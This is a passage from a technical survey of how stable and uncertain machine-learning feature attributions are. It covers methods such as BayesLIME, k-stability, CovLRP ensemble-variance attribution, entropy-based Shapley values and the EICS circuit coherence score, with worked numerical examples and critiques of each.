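Sampling does not need smoothing, but Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with λ of 0.5 or more, often raised the stability rate. They offer a theorem to explain this, in which smoothing raises the lower bound on the rate from 1 − Q/γ to 1 − λQ/γ. Here γ is the distance from the model's score to the decision boundary, and Q measures how much the added features can move the score. For example, a bound of 0.6 rises to 0.8 when λ is 0.5.

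The published proof omits the interactions between an added feature and one already selected. If a classifier outputs 1 only when features 1 and 2 are both visible, adding feature 2 to an explanation containing feature 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the paper's formula gives a change of 0. Including the missing terms makes Q larger, but smoothing still shrinks each term by at least a factor of λ, so a bound of the same form still holds.

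A larger problem is that the theorem holds γ fixed, while smoothing can also move the score closer to the boundary. For example, if a score adds up the contributions of the visible features and its sign determines the predicted class, smoothing multiplies the score by λ, which shrinks its changes and its distance from zero by the same factor. Every prediction and the true stability rate stay the same, even though the bound improves. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for mild smoothing than the theorem is.

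### Results on images and text

Jin and colleagues tested three image networks (a Vision Transformer, ResNet50 and ResNet18) on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. For text, they tested the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets, treating each token as a feature. They compared LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, MFABA (another gradient-based method) and a random selection, always keeping the top 25 per cent of features. On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and every method beat the random selection. On text, the differences between methods were less clear.

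They tested mild smoothing on 200 photographs and 200 tweets of at least 40 tokens, with randomly selected features. ResNet50 and ResNet18 gained the most stability. The Vision Transformer and RoBERTa lost accuracy more gradually as smoothing increased, which the researchers attribute to random masking in those models' training. Smoothing made even randomly chosen features more stable because it made the classifier less sensitive to its input. At λ = 0 the classifier ignores the input, so every explanation has a stability rate of 1.

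The paper reports that sampling gives stronger certificates than multiplicative smoothing, whose guarantees stop at a radius of 1/(2λ). But the two certificates are measured differently. For smoothing, the researchers plot the share of images on which no addition can change the smoothed classifier's prediction, while for soft stability they plot the share of additions that leave the original classifier's prediction unchanged. An image on which 90 per cent of additions leave the prediction unchanged therefore counts as 0.9 in the soft stability average and as zero for smoothing.

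The stability rate compares each enlarged explanation with the original explanation, not with the full image. If an explainer selected only background patches, the model might predict "coral reef" from them and still do so with two or three more patches. The explanation would be stable even though the model predicts "turtle" from the full image. An analyst therefore needs to check that the selected features alone reproduce the full-image prediction. Jin and colleagues also warn that the rate depends on the analyst's choice of how many features to select and how to mask the rest.

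### LIME and its credible intervals

LIME starts from an input and makes N perturbed copies by switching features on and off, for instance by hiding regions of an image. It runs the model f on each copy z and gives the copy a weight π(z) that is larger the closer the copy is to the original. It then chooses the coefficients φ of a linear model that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − φ · z)²

LIME's attributions are coefficients that depend on which perturbed copies of the input it happens to draw. In seminar slides, Slack (2022) shows two different LIME explanations of the same input, one from 200 perturbations and one from 2,000.

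BayesLIME puts a range around each coefficient. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, assume that the model's output equals the linear prediction plus a normally distributed error with variance σ²/π(z). The weight π(z) is smaller for perturbed copies farther from the original input, so those copies count for less. They start with broad probability distributions, called priors, for the coefficients and σ², and update them with the model's outputs on the perturbed copies to get a probability distribution for each coefficient. The central 95 per cent of that distribution is a credible interval, which contains the coefficient with 95 per cent probability if the assumptions hold. They apply the same method to SHAP, whose scores a weighted linear fit can also estimate, and call this version BayesSHAP.

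The interval narrows as the number of perturbations grows. If each feature is on in half of the copies, and the priors have little influence, the standard deviation of a coefficient is roughly

√(4s² / (π̄N))

where s² is the weighted average squared error of the linear fit and π̄ is the average weight. Suppose s² is 0.04 and π̄ is 0.5. After 200 perturbations the standard deviation is 0.04, and the 95 per cent interval reaches 0.078 either side of the estimate. A coefficient of 0.05 could then be negative. After 2,000 perturbations the interval reaches only 0.025 either side, and the coefficient is clearly positive.

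BayesLIME uses this relation to decide how long to keep sampling. After a first batch of S perturbations, the analyst chooses how far the interval may reach either side, W, and calculates how many more are needed:

4s² · 1.96² / (π̄W²) − S

In the example, W = 0.02 requires about 3,070 perturbations in total, or 2,870 after the first 200. The calculation assumes that s² and π̄ from the first batch are typical of later ones. BayesLIME can also choose which perturbations to run next, favouring those whose outputs the current linear fit predicts with the most uncertainty. This reduces the number of model runs, which helps when each run takes a lot of compute. Choosing perturbations this way may also change the attributions, because the best linear fit to a curved surface depends on where the sample points lie.

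### Calibration and its limits

Slack and colleagues tested the calibration of the 95 per cent intervals by counting how often they contained the coefficient from the same linear fit on 10,000 perturbations, which was treated as the true value. The test therefore checks whether an interval from a small sample contains the estimate a much larger sample would give. It cannot show whether a linear model describes the network well.

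Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. If all combinations are equally common and have equal weight, the average output is 0.5 with or without the first feature, and likewise for the second. A linear fit with a constant term therefore gives both features a coefficient of 0. With 100,000 perturbations, the credible interval extends only about 0.006 on either side of 0, even though the two features fully determine the output. BayesLIME would still pass the calibration test, because the fit on 10,000 perturbations also gives coefficients close to 0.

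The analyst could notice the problem from the error of the fit, s². In this example it stays at 0.25, the whole variance of the output, however many perturbations LIME draws. A narrow interval with a large s² means that BayesLIME has precisely estimated the coefficients of a poor approximation.

The interval also doesn't account for the analyst's choice of settings. Changing how features are hidden or how closeness is defined can produce another linear fit with its own narrow interval, and the two intervals may not overlap.

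BayesLIME also takes the trained model as given. Its intervals express uncertainty only about the explanation of that model, and they need not be any wider if the model was trained on only a few examples. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx et al., 2022) instead assumes that an unknown true model generated the data, and it builds a set of explanations that contains the true model's explanation with high probability.

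### Rankings that survive a rerun

Readers often use an attribution for its ranking, and separate intervals for each feature do not show directly how far down the ranking is reliable. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run the same explainer many times on the same model and input. For each feature they estimate the distribution of its scores across the runs. They compare the distributions p and q of two features with a continuous version of the Jaccard index, subtracted from 1:

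d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every pair among the k top-ranked features has a distance of at least a threshold l. Conti and colleagues set l to 0.9.

Suppose two features have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation σ and average scores that differ by Δ. The distance is (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), where z = Δ/(2σ) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It reaches 0.9 when the averages are about 2.67 standard deviations apart. At that separation, if the two scores vary independently, about 3 per cent of runs would put the features in the wrong order.

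This applies to an analyst who runs the explainer once. Averaging many runs gives a more reliable ranking, but k-stability does not reflect the improvement. If two averages differ by one standard deviation, d is 0.55 and the pair fails. Yet the averages of 50 runs would almost always come out in the right order, because averaging reduces the standard deviation of each score by a factor of about seven.

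Conti and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, random scores and DiCE, which looks for altered inputs that change the prediction. They used four tabular datasets and ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 cases. When the model was a random forest, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's on every case in Churn and Diabetes, on 96 per cent of cases in Mobile and on 74 per cent in Heart Disease. On Churn and Diabetes, SHAP drew enough samples to return almost identical scores every time, so its lead there reflects the number of samples. DiCE tied with random scores on 96 per cent of the Churn cases. Every method gets a k of at least 1, because a single feature has nothing to overlap with.

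A group of features can be reliable even when the order within it is not. Conti and colleagues also checked whether LIME's top features were all separate from the remaining ones. On Churn, the top six formed a separate group in about 60 per cent of cases, but the top four did so in only about 30 per cent. An analyst could report those six features without ranking them.

A pair of features can also pass even when neither ranks above the other. If two features have the same average score but one varies twelve times as widely as the other, their distributions overlap so little that d is 0.905, and the pair passes. Conti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also point out that an explainer that always returned arbitrary but distinct scores would get the highest possible k, as the constant attribution in the previous section would.

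### The same text after retraining

BayesLIME and k-stability both hold the trained model fixed. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert varied the model and used an explainer that makes no random draws. They trained CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times to sort newspaper articles into information and opinion, changing only the training seed. They kept the 100 most accurate versions, whose best and worst accuracies did not differ significantly, and explained only texts that all 100 put in the same class.

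The explanations still differed. For one short text, the researchers listed each version's seven highest-scoring words. When training adjusted the whole network, most of the text's words appeared on at least one of the 100 lists. When training adjusted only the final classification layers, the lists contained just ten different words. These versions shared all their earlier layers, so the seed affected much less of the network.

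Bogaert and colleagues measure agreement by correlating each version's word scores with the average scores of other versions. An earlier measure, the signal-to-noise ratio, divides the variation between words in the average explanation by the variation between seeds for the same word. This ratio can miss changes in how the versions rank the words. Suppose two versions give four words the scores (2, 3, 4, 5) and (0, 1, 2, 3). The average is (1, 2, 3, 4), and both versions correlate perfectly with it. If the scores are instead (2, 1, 4, 3) and (0, 3, 2, 5), the average and the spread for each word are the same, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not change. But the versions rank the words differently, and their correlations with the average fall to 0.60 and 0.87.

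The correlation does not change when every word's score shifts by the same amount, as with the difference of 2 between the first pair of versions. Bogaert and colleagues therefore use it to compare settings and then plot the spread of each word's scores for individual texts. The average explanation may not describe how any one of the 100 networks works.

Rerunning the explainer on a single network would not show how scores vary between networks trained with different seeds. BayesLIME intervals for that network could be very narrow and still exclude the scores of an equally accurate network trained with another seed.

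## Second-order attribution of an ensemble's disagreement

Networks trained with different seeds can differ in their predictions as well as their explanations. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) attribute the disagreement between predictions to input features, to show which parts of an input make an ensemble uncertain. They calculate this from each network's attributions, the same kind of data Bogaert and colleagues used to measure how explanations vary.

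A deep ensemble consists of networks with the same design, trained separately from different initial weights. When the networks predict a number, the variance between their predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge or data, but cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the process that generates the data. Monte Carlo dropout produces an ensemble with less compute by running one trained network several times, switching off random units each time, and treating each run as a member.

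### From a variance to a covariance

Suppose M members give the outputs y₁, …, y_M for an input x, with average ȳ. The predictive variance is

s² = (1/M) Σₘ (yₘ − ȳ)²

Multiplying out the brackets turns it into a weighted sum of products of outputs:

s² = Σₘ Σₙ bₘₙ · yₘyₙ

The weight bₘₙ is 1/M − 1/M² when m = n and −1/M² otherwise. With two members, s² = ¼y₁² + ¼y₂² − ½y₁y₂ = (y₁ − y₂)²/4.

The next step attributes each product to pairs of features. Write Rᵢₘ for the attribution of feature i in member m. If each member's attributions add up to its output, then

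yₘyₙ = (Σᵢ Rᵢₘ)(Σⱼ Rⱼₙ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ RᵢₘRⱼₙ

so every pair of features (i, j) has its own term, RᵢₘRⱼₙ. The table of these terms is called the outer product of the two lists of attributions. Adding up the tables with the weights bₘₙ gives the covariance matrix of the members' attributions:

Cᵢⱼ = (1/M) Σₘ (Rᵢₘ − R̄ᵢ)(Rⱼₘ − R̄ⱼ)

where R̄ᵢ is the average attribution of feature i. The diagonal entry Cᵢᵢ is the variance of that feature's attribution across members. The entry for two different features is positive if members with above-average scores for one tend to have above-average scores for the other.

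The analyst therefore only has to run an ordinary attribution method once on each member and compute the covariance of the attributions across members. Bley and colleagues call the result CovGI when the method is gradient times input, and CovLRP when it is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP works backwards through the network from the output, dividing each unit's score among the units that feed into it according to their contributions.

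The entries of C add up to s² whenever each member's attributions add up to its output, a property Bley and colleagues call conservation. They also show that a feature with zero attribution in every member has only zeros in its row and column. Conservation can fail when the members have constant terms. If one member outputs x₁ + 1 and another outputs x₁ − 1, the variance is 1 for every input, but both members have the same attribution for x₁, so C contains only zeros. Similarly, if a method measures attributions from a baseline, C explains only the disagreement about how far the prediction differs from the baseline prediction, not disagreement about the baseline prediction itself.

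For linear members with weights wᵢₘ and no constant term, the attribution is wᵢₘxᵢ and the matrix becomes

Cᵢⱼ = Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) · xᵢxⱼ

A feature contributes on its own if its value is not zero and the members have different weights for it. A ReLU network is linear within each small region of its inputs, so a similar formula holds for CovGI:

Cᵢⱼ = ½ · (∂²s² / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ) · xᵢxⱼ

The second derivatives of the predictive variance form its Hessian. Bley and colleagues call the attribution second-order because it assigns the variance to products of pairs of features. These feature products come from the products of outputs in the variance formula.

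*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* uses the same term for applying integrated gradients twice to divide one model's prediction among pairs of features. On a linear model, that method gives every pair of different features a score of 0 because the features do not interact. The covariance matrix of a linear ensemble can have non-zero entries for such pairs because squaring the differences between members multiplies the features together.

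The matrix for an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 2.5 billion entries, so Bley and colleagues summarise it in two ways. The diagonal summary keeps only Cᵢᵢ for each feature. The marginal summary adds up each feature's whole row, which splits each interaction equally between the two features involved. Marginal scores add up to the predictive variance, but diagonal scores usually do not. Diagonal scores are variances, so they cannot be negative and never show that a feature reduces uncertainty.

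### Equal predictions, different reasons

If an ensemble consists of two linear models with weights (2, 1) and (0, −1), its members predict 3 and −1 for the input (1, 1), and the variance of the predictions is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. The attributions equal the weights because both features are 1. Their average is (1, 0), and the two members differ from it by (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Every entry of the covariance matrix is then 1, and the four entries add up to 4, the variance of the predictions.

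If the second model's weights are instead (0, 3), both models predict 3, so the variance is 0. The average attribution is (1, 2), and the two models' attributions differ from it by (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The matrix has 1s on the diagonal and −1s elsewhere.

| | Weights (2, 1) and (0, −1) | Weights (2, 1) and (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 3 and −1 | 3 and 3 |
| Predictive variance | 4 | 0 |
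| Diagonal summary | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Marginal summary | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

The diagonal is the same for both ensembles. When both models predict 3, feature 1 accounts for two thirds of the prediction in one model and none of it in the other.

The sum of all the entries is the predictive variance. The sum of the diagonal entries, 2 for both ensembles, is the average squared distance between a member's attributions and the average attribution. It measures one form of explanation uncertainty, the spread that comes from having trained one model rather than another. The two sums differ by the sum of the off-diagonal entries. These can cancel the diagonal, so the predictive variance can be zero even when the explanations are very uncertain. They can also make the predictive variance much larger than the diagonal sum. If 10,000 pixel scores are all 0.01 above their averages in one member of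 a two-member ensemble and 0.01 below in the other, the diagonal adds up to 1 but the predictive variance is 10,000.

Models that agree on one input for different reasons may disagree on others. For the models with weights (2, 1) and (0, 3), the predictive variance at any input is (x₁ − x₂)². If the two features were always equal in the training data, both models would fit equally well and training could produce either. But for a new input of (1, 0), they predict 2 and 0. Large diagonal entries at an input where the models agree can therefore indicate that they may disagree once the features stop moving together.

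*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* uses the diagonal, which is the variance of the explanations, to explain predictive uncertainty, provided that the attribution method is linear in the prediction and its scores add up to the prediction. Both linear ensembles in the table meet these conditions, yet the diagonal is (1, 1) even where there is no predictive variance. So the conditions justify using the whole matrix but not the diagonal alone. They also exclude LIME and sampled versions of SHAP, whose random draws add to the spread of the explanations. Ten identical copies of a network would have no predictive variance, but ten separate LIME runs on them would still give a positive diagonal.

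To use the diagonal as a measure of explanation uncertainty, the analyst has to decide which other models the ensemble represents. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that attributions should plausibly carry uncertainty from training, but calls a principled framework for this an open problem. A small ensemble also estimates the spread poorly. If attributions are normally distributed across training runs, a variance estimated from M members has a relative standard error of about √(2/(M − 1)), which is 47 per cent for ten members and 71 per cent for five.

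Adding members to an ensemble does not help if they all make the same mistake. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that epistemic uncertainty fell almost to zero in ensembles of graph neural networks because the members had learned very similar functions. Such an ensemble has almost no disagreement for a second-order attribution to explain.

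### Feature flipping on seven datasets

Bley and colleagues tested their explanations with feature flipping. They removed an input's features one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and recorded the predictive variance after each removal. They replaced each removed feature with a value drawn from an estimate of its distribution given the remaining features. If the features with the highest scores are the main sources of uncertainty, the variance should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve of variance against the number of features removed indicates a better explanation.

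They used seven regression datasets, including house prices, wine quality, bicycle hire and electricity prices. Each deep ensemble had ten networks with hidden layers of 900, 600 and 300 units, and each dropout ensemble had ten runs of one such network. They averaged the area over the 100 test cases with the highest predictive variance in each dataset. The ordinary attribution methods in the comparison treated s² as the output to explain. These are the averages over the seven datasets:

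| Method | Deep ensembles | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, marginal | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| CovGI, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| CovGI, marginal | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Gradient times input | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.482 | 0.510 |

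The diagonal of CovLRP had the best average for both kinds of ensemble, with an area 7 per cent smaller than LRP's for deep ensembles and 11 per cent smaller for dropout, but other methods did better on some datasets. On kin8nm, a dataset about a robot arm, sampled Shapley values scored 0.357 for deep ensembles, against 0.375 for the CovLRP diagonal and 0.372 for its marginal version. With dropout on the Seoul bicycle data, the CovGI diagonal was best at 0.584, against 0.594 for CovLRP. Several other results were tied or very close, such as 0.396 and 0.397 for the two CovLRP summaries on wine quality. Bley and colleagues report no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be noise.

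Sensitivity analysis, which scores each feature by the derivative of the variance s², came last. The derivative measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature, but flipping replaces the feature's whole value.

The other comparisons are easier to interpret with a linear ensemble. If removing a feature means setting it to 0, the Shapley values of s² are exactly the marginal scores. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 gives the same scores, and gradient times input gives twice those scores, so all these methods rank the features identically. Real networks are not linear, but the CovGI marginal and gradient times input still had almost equal averages, 0.343 and 0.338 for deep ensembles and 0.434 and 0.432 for dropout. The marginal keeps the interactions between features and gave no improvement over gradient times input, so CovGI's improvement came from discarding them.

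Bley and colleagues suggest that discarding the interactions can improve the explanation because interactions are hard to assign to single features and hold only near the original input. As flipping changes more features, the interactions calculated at the start become unreliable. The order of removal matters even in a linear ensemble. Removing feature i first reduces the variance by twice its marginal score minus its diagonal score, while removing it last reduces the variance by its diagonal score.

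The diagonal can miss whether setting a feature to 0 raises or lowers the variance. In the earlier example, the diagonal is (1, 1) for both ensembles, but setting feature 1 to 0 lowers the variance from 4 to 1 when the weights are (2, 1) and (0, −1), and raises it from 0 to 1 when they are (2, 1) and (0, 3). Bley and colleagues chose the 100 most uncertain cases from each dataset, so their test contained few, if any, cases where the members agreed for different reasons.

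### Missing eyeglasses and volatile electricity prices

In another experiment, Bley and colleagues created a known source of uncertainty by leaving out every photograph with eyeglasses when they trained an ensemble of five image networks to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female. They then trained a copy of the ensemble further on the omitted photographs, which raised its accuracy from 97.9 to 98.2 per cent. The same procedure with hats raised accuracy from 98 to 98.3 per cent.

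For each missing item, the experiment used the 100 test photographs containing it whose predictive variance fell most after the extra training. The diagonal of CovLRP attributed much of the original uncertainty to the eyeglasses or hats, and this part shrank once the ensemble had trained on such photographs. An analyst could use a result like this to decide what data to collect. However, choosing the photographs with the largest drops in variance made a clear result more likely, because the missing item was probably the main cause of uncertainty in them. The experiment doesn't show how well the method works on a typical uncertain photograph.

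Bley and colleagues also studied hourly electricity prices in Germany. They trained ten networks on data from 2019 to predict the next day's 24 prices from past prices, renewable production and demand. During a storm in February 2020, wind power and the ensemble's variance were both very high. The off-diagonal entries linked much of this variance to high renewable production combined with low demand around midnight. The researchers therefore looked at residual demand (demand minus renewable production). Over the whole month, the variance tended to be higher when residual demand was lower.

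This analysis treats the ensemble's variance as a model of price volatility. High renewable production can make prices volatile because fossil-fuel plants may sell below cost to avoid the expense of reducing their output. But variance between networks measures disagreement about the predicted price, and networks trained on 2019 data could disagree about a storm simply because that data included few similar days. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* warns against treating an ensemble's spread as total predictive uncertainty. Checking the explanation against actual price movements would help show whether the variance reflects volatile prices or unfamiliar weather.

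### Shapley values applied to entropy

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that can explain noise in the data as well as disagreement between models. In one example, an outcome Y is normally distributed with mean X and standard deviation Z, and X and Z are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best prediction of Y is X, so ordinary Shapley values attribute the prediction entirely to X, even though Z determines how far Y is likely to fall from it. An ensemble trained only to predict the average of Y would not reveal Z's effect either, because with enough data its members would all predict X and their variance would approach 0.

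Watson and colleagues apply Shapley values to entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities p, entropy is −Σ p ln p. It is 0.693 for a fair coin and about 0.06 for a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. If h(x) is the entropy of the model's prediction at input x, the value of a set S of known features is

v(S) = E[h(X) | X_S = x_S]

which is the average entropy when those features keep their values and the others vary. The resulting Shapley values add up to h(x) minus the average entropy over the data. In the example, the entropy is ln Z plus a constant, and the average of ln Z is −1. At Z = 0.5, Z therefore has an attribution of ln 0.5 + 1 = 0.31 and X has 0.

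For classification, an ensemble can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose there are two classes, and one model gives the first class a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.1. The average prediction, 0.5, has an entropy of 0.693, but each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.325. Watson and colleagues treat the average of the models' entropies, 0.325, as aleatoric and the remaining 0.368 as epistemic. If both models had given 0.5, all 0.693 would have been aleatoric. The analyst can apply Shapley values to either part or to the total.

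The researchers tested the method on simulated data in which five features determined the variance of the outcome and five others determined its mean. They trained one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the size of the first model's errors. In each model, the Shapley values of the five irrelevant features clustered around 0. In tests on four real datasets, they added a little noise to one randomly chosen feature of the test cases, and that feature received large attributions.

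Shapley values measure uncertainty relative to the average, so they can be negative. If both features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average predictive variance is 2 for both linear ensembles. The Shapley values of the variance at (1, 1) are then (1, 1) for the ensemble whose variance is 4 and (−1, −1) for the ensemble whose variance is 0. These values distinguish the two ensembles, which the diagonal does not, but they do not show that the models in the zero-variance ensemble make the same prediction with different feature attributions.

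The calculation also takes much more compute, even though Watson and colleagues sample subsets of features, as practical versions of SHAP do. The compute needed for CovLRP grows only in proportion to the number of ensemble members.

For the 24 hourly prices, Bley and colleagues added up the variances of the separate outputs. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, point out that explaining outputs separately misses features that affect only the dependence between them. If two forecasts each have a variance of 1 and a feature changes their correlation from 0 to 0.9, the sum of the variances stays at 2. The joint entropy falls by 0.83, because knowing one outcome now reduces the uncertainty about the other much more. Koenen and colleagues calculate separate Shapley values for the entropy of each output, for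 the entropy of each output given the earlier ones, and for the joint entropy.

### Eight metrics for uncertainty attributions

Feature flipping measures only one quality of an explanation. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* applies eight metrics to the diagonal method of Bley and colleagues, combining it with several attribution methods. It uses two datasets, one of wine quality with 11 features and one of handwritten digits (MNIST). The ensembles came from dropout and from dropconnect, which switches off random weights instead of units. These are some of the results for wine quality with dropout:

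| Metric | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping (lower is better) | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Repeatability, cosine (higher is better) | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability, rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Relative input stability (lower is better) | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Complexity (lower is better) | 1.704 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
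| Relative rank improvement (higher is better) | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |

Complexity is the entropy of the attribution after rescaling its scores to add up to 1. For 11 features, its maximum is ln 11, or 2.398, which occurs when all the scores are equal. The sampled Shapley scores had a complexity of 2.378, so they were nearly equal, probably because sampling noise added a similar amount of variance to every feature. This would also explain their other results. Two nearly uniform lists have a high cosine similarity even if their rankings are unrelated. A constant attribution has perfect input stability, and a nearly uniform one changes little when the input changes, which is why the sampled Shapley values had the best input stability of the three methods.

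Relative rank improvement tests whether a feature is assigned more of the uncertainty when its value is unusual. The researchers moved one wine feature to four standard deviations above its average and checked whether its rank rose. The rank usually rose with integrated gradients but tended to fall with LIME and sampled Shapley values. For the digits, the researchers inverted 25 random patches of each image, and the average improvement was negative for every method. They could not tell whether the attributions or the metric caused this.

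The flipping scores on wine quality are also much worse than the 0.489 that Bley and colleagues obtained with dropout and CovLRP on a dataset of the same name. The networks were different, and Bley and colleagues used the 100 most uncertain cases, while *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* drew its cases at random. Replacing features in an extreme case tends to make it more ordinary, which can reduce the variance even if the explanation is poor. In an ordinary case, the replacements may create an unusual combination of values and add uncertainty.

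The two datasets also differed in how much the attribution methods agreed about which cases scored well on flipping. The average rank correlation between methods was 0.821 on wine quality but only 0.036 on the digits.

Another of the eight metrics, uncertainty conveyance similarity, compares the diagonal with a first-derivative estimate of how much the random switching of units or weights should spread each attribution. This metric and relative rank improvement are both meant to measure how reliably uncertainty reaches the right features, but their scores on individual cases were almost uncorrelated. An attribution can follow the ensemble's own randomness closely and still fail to pick out a feature with an unusual value. The researchers conclude that no single metric is enough to judge an uncertainty attribution.

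## A coherence score for a circuit on one input

Disagreement within an ensemble can be a sign that an answer is unreliable, but calculating it requires several networks or several runs of one network. In *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* (September 2025), Krasnovsky proposed a warning sign that needs only one run of one model. The analyst starts with a known circuit, such as the attention heads and MLP layers that retrieve a fact, and checks whether it is working coherently on the current prompt. Krasnovsky hypothesizes that a circuit is less coherent when the model makes up an answer than when it retrieves a correct one.

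The proposed Effective-Information Consistency Score (EICS) combines two quantities, inconsistency and emergence. Inconsistency is how far each component's activity differs from what a neighbouring component's activity predicts. Emergence is how much more information the whole circuit carries than its parts do separately. The score is high when emergence is high and inconsistency is low.

### Inconsistency between neighbours

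Write a_u for the activity of node u and J_uv for the Jacobian of node v with respect to u. If v depends only on u, and in direct proportion, then J_uv · a_u equals a_v. For example, if u has an activity of 2 and v multiplies its input by 3, the predicted and actual activities of v are both 6. Krasnovsky adds up the squared prediction errors over all the circuit's edges and scales them by the size of the activities:

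C = √(Σ ‖J_uv · a_u − a_v‖²) / √(Σ (‖a_u‖² + ‖a_v‖²))

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If v's activity in the example were 5 instead of 6, C would be 1 / √(4 + 25), or 0.19.

The formula comes from the mathematics of cellular sheaves. *Neural Networks as Local-to-Global Computations* (Bosca and Ghrist, 2026) defines a cellular sheaf on a graph as a space of possible values for each node and edge, with linear maps from each node's space to the spaces of its edges. The discrepancy on an edge is the difference between the values mapped to it from its two ends. A global section is a set of node values with no discrepancy on any edge. In EICS, the Jacobian maps u's activity to the edge, and v's activity is left unchanged. *Sheaf Cohomology of Linear Predictive Coding Networks* (2025) uses the same convention for networks that learn by predicting their own activity,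 where the discrepancies are prediction errors.

### Effective information and emergence

Effective information measures how much setting a system's current state determines its next state. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) explains that it is a mutual information calculated from interventions, so it does not depend on how often the states occur in the data. A system shows causal emergence when a coarser description of it has more effective information than a finer one.

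In one system with four states, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to one of those three at random, and state 4 always leads back to itself. Setting each state equally often gives 0.81 bits of effective information. Grouping the first three states as A and calling the fourth B makes the randomness among the first three irrelevant, because A always leads to A and B to B. Setting A and B equally often therefore gives 1 bit.

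This gain depends on how often each state occurs. If A occurs three quarters of the time, as it did before the grouping, the coarse description also gives 0.81 bits. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised the possible criticism that mutual information calculated from observed frequencies is no higher in the coarse description.

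Krasnovsky compares the whole circuit with its parts, not a coarse description with a fine one. EICS also replaces real interventions with an assumption that small random changes reach the circuit equally in every direction. If a part has Jacobian J and adds a little random noise, its effective information is approximately

EI(J) = ½ ln det(I + α · JᵀJ)

where α is the variance of the input changes divided by the variance of the noise. For a single number multiplied by a gain g, this is ½ ln(1 + αg²), half the logarithm of the output's variance relative to the noise. Write J_M for the Jacobian from the circuit's inputs to its outputs, and J_v for the Jacobian of node v. The normalised emergence is

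E = max(0, EI(J_M) − Σ EI(J_v)) / EI(J_M)

again with a small constant in the denominator. The final score is

EICS = E / (1 + C)

EICS is at least 0 and less than 1, because E is in that range and C is never negative. There is no fixed passing score. Krasnovsky recommends choosing a threshold from labelled examples and reporting both parts, so readers can see which one caused a low score.

### Computing the score

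The analyst runs the model once, records the activity of every node in the circuit and calculates the inconsistency. This calculation requires Jacobian-vector products, which give a Jacobian's effect on one vector without building the whole matrix. It takes one product per source node, or about 10 to 20 for a medium-sized circuit. The analyst then calculates the effective information of the whole circuit and of its nodes, and combines the results.

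Krasnovsky estimates that the exact calculation takes as much compute as 5 to 15 ordinary runs of the model, and that a fast version takes as much as 2 to 6. The fast version uses the approximation EI(J) ≈ (α/2) · ‖J‖², where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J. This approximation is accurate when α times the largest squared gain is far below 1. EICS is "single-pass" in the sense that it uses the activity from one run, although it takes more compute than one run.

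### Checking inconsistency with single numbers

The following check of the formulas on a simple circuit is not in Krasnovsky's paper. Suppose a node adds two inputs of 1, so its activity is 2. Each input alone predicts an activity of 1, so each edge has an error of 1, and the squared errors add up to 2. Each edge contributes 1² + 2² = 5 to the denominator, or 10 in total. C is therefore √(2/10) ≈ 0.45, even though the node adds its inputs correctly and without noise.

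With ten inputs of 1, C rises to 0.90. With two inputs, 1 and −1, the sum is 0 and C is 1, so a component that correctly cancels another's output looks very inconsistent. In real circuits, a transformer component usually reads the sum of many earlier components' outputs, so C may vary between prompts just because the balance of those outputs varies.

Bosca and Ghrist avoid this problem by putting all the inputs to a step, including its constant terms, on one edge. In the example, the map (1, 1) applied to the inputs (1, 1) gives 2, which is the node's activity. They prove that an ordinary run of a ReLU network then has no discrepancy on any edge, so the discrepancy cannot separate correct answers from wrong ones.

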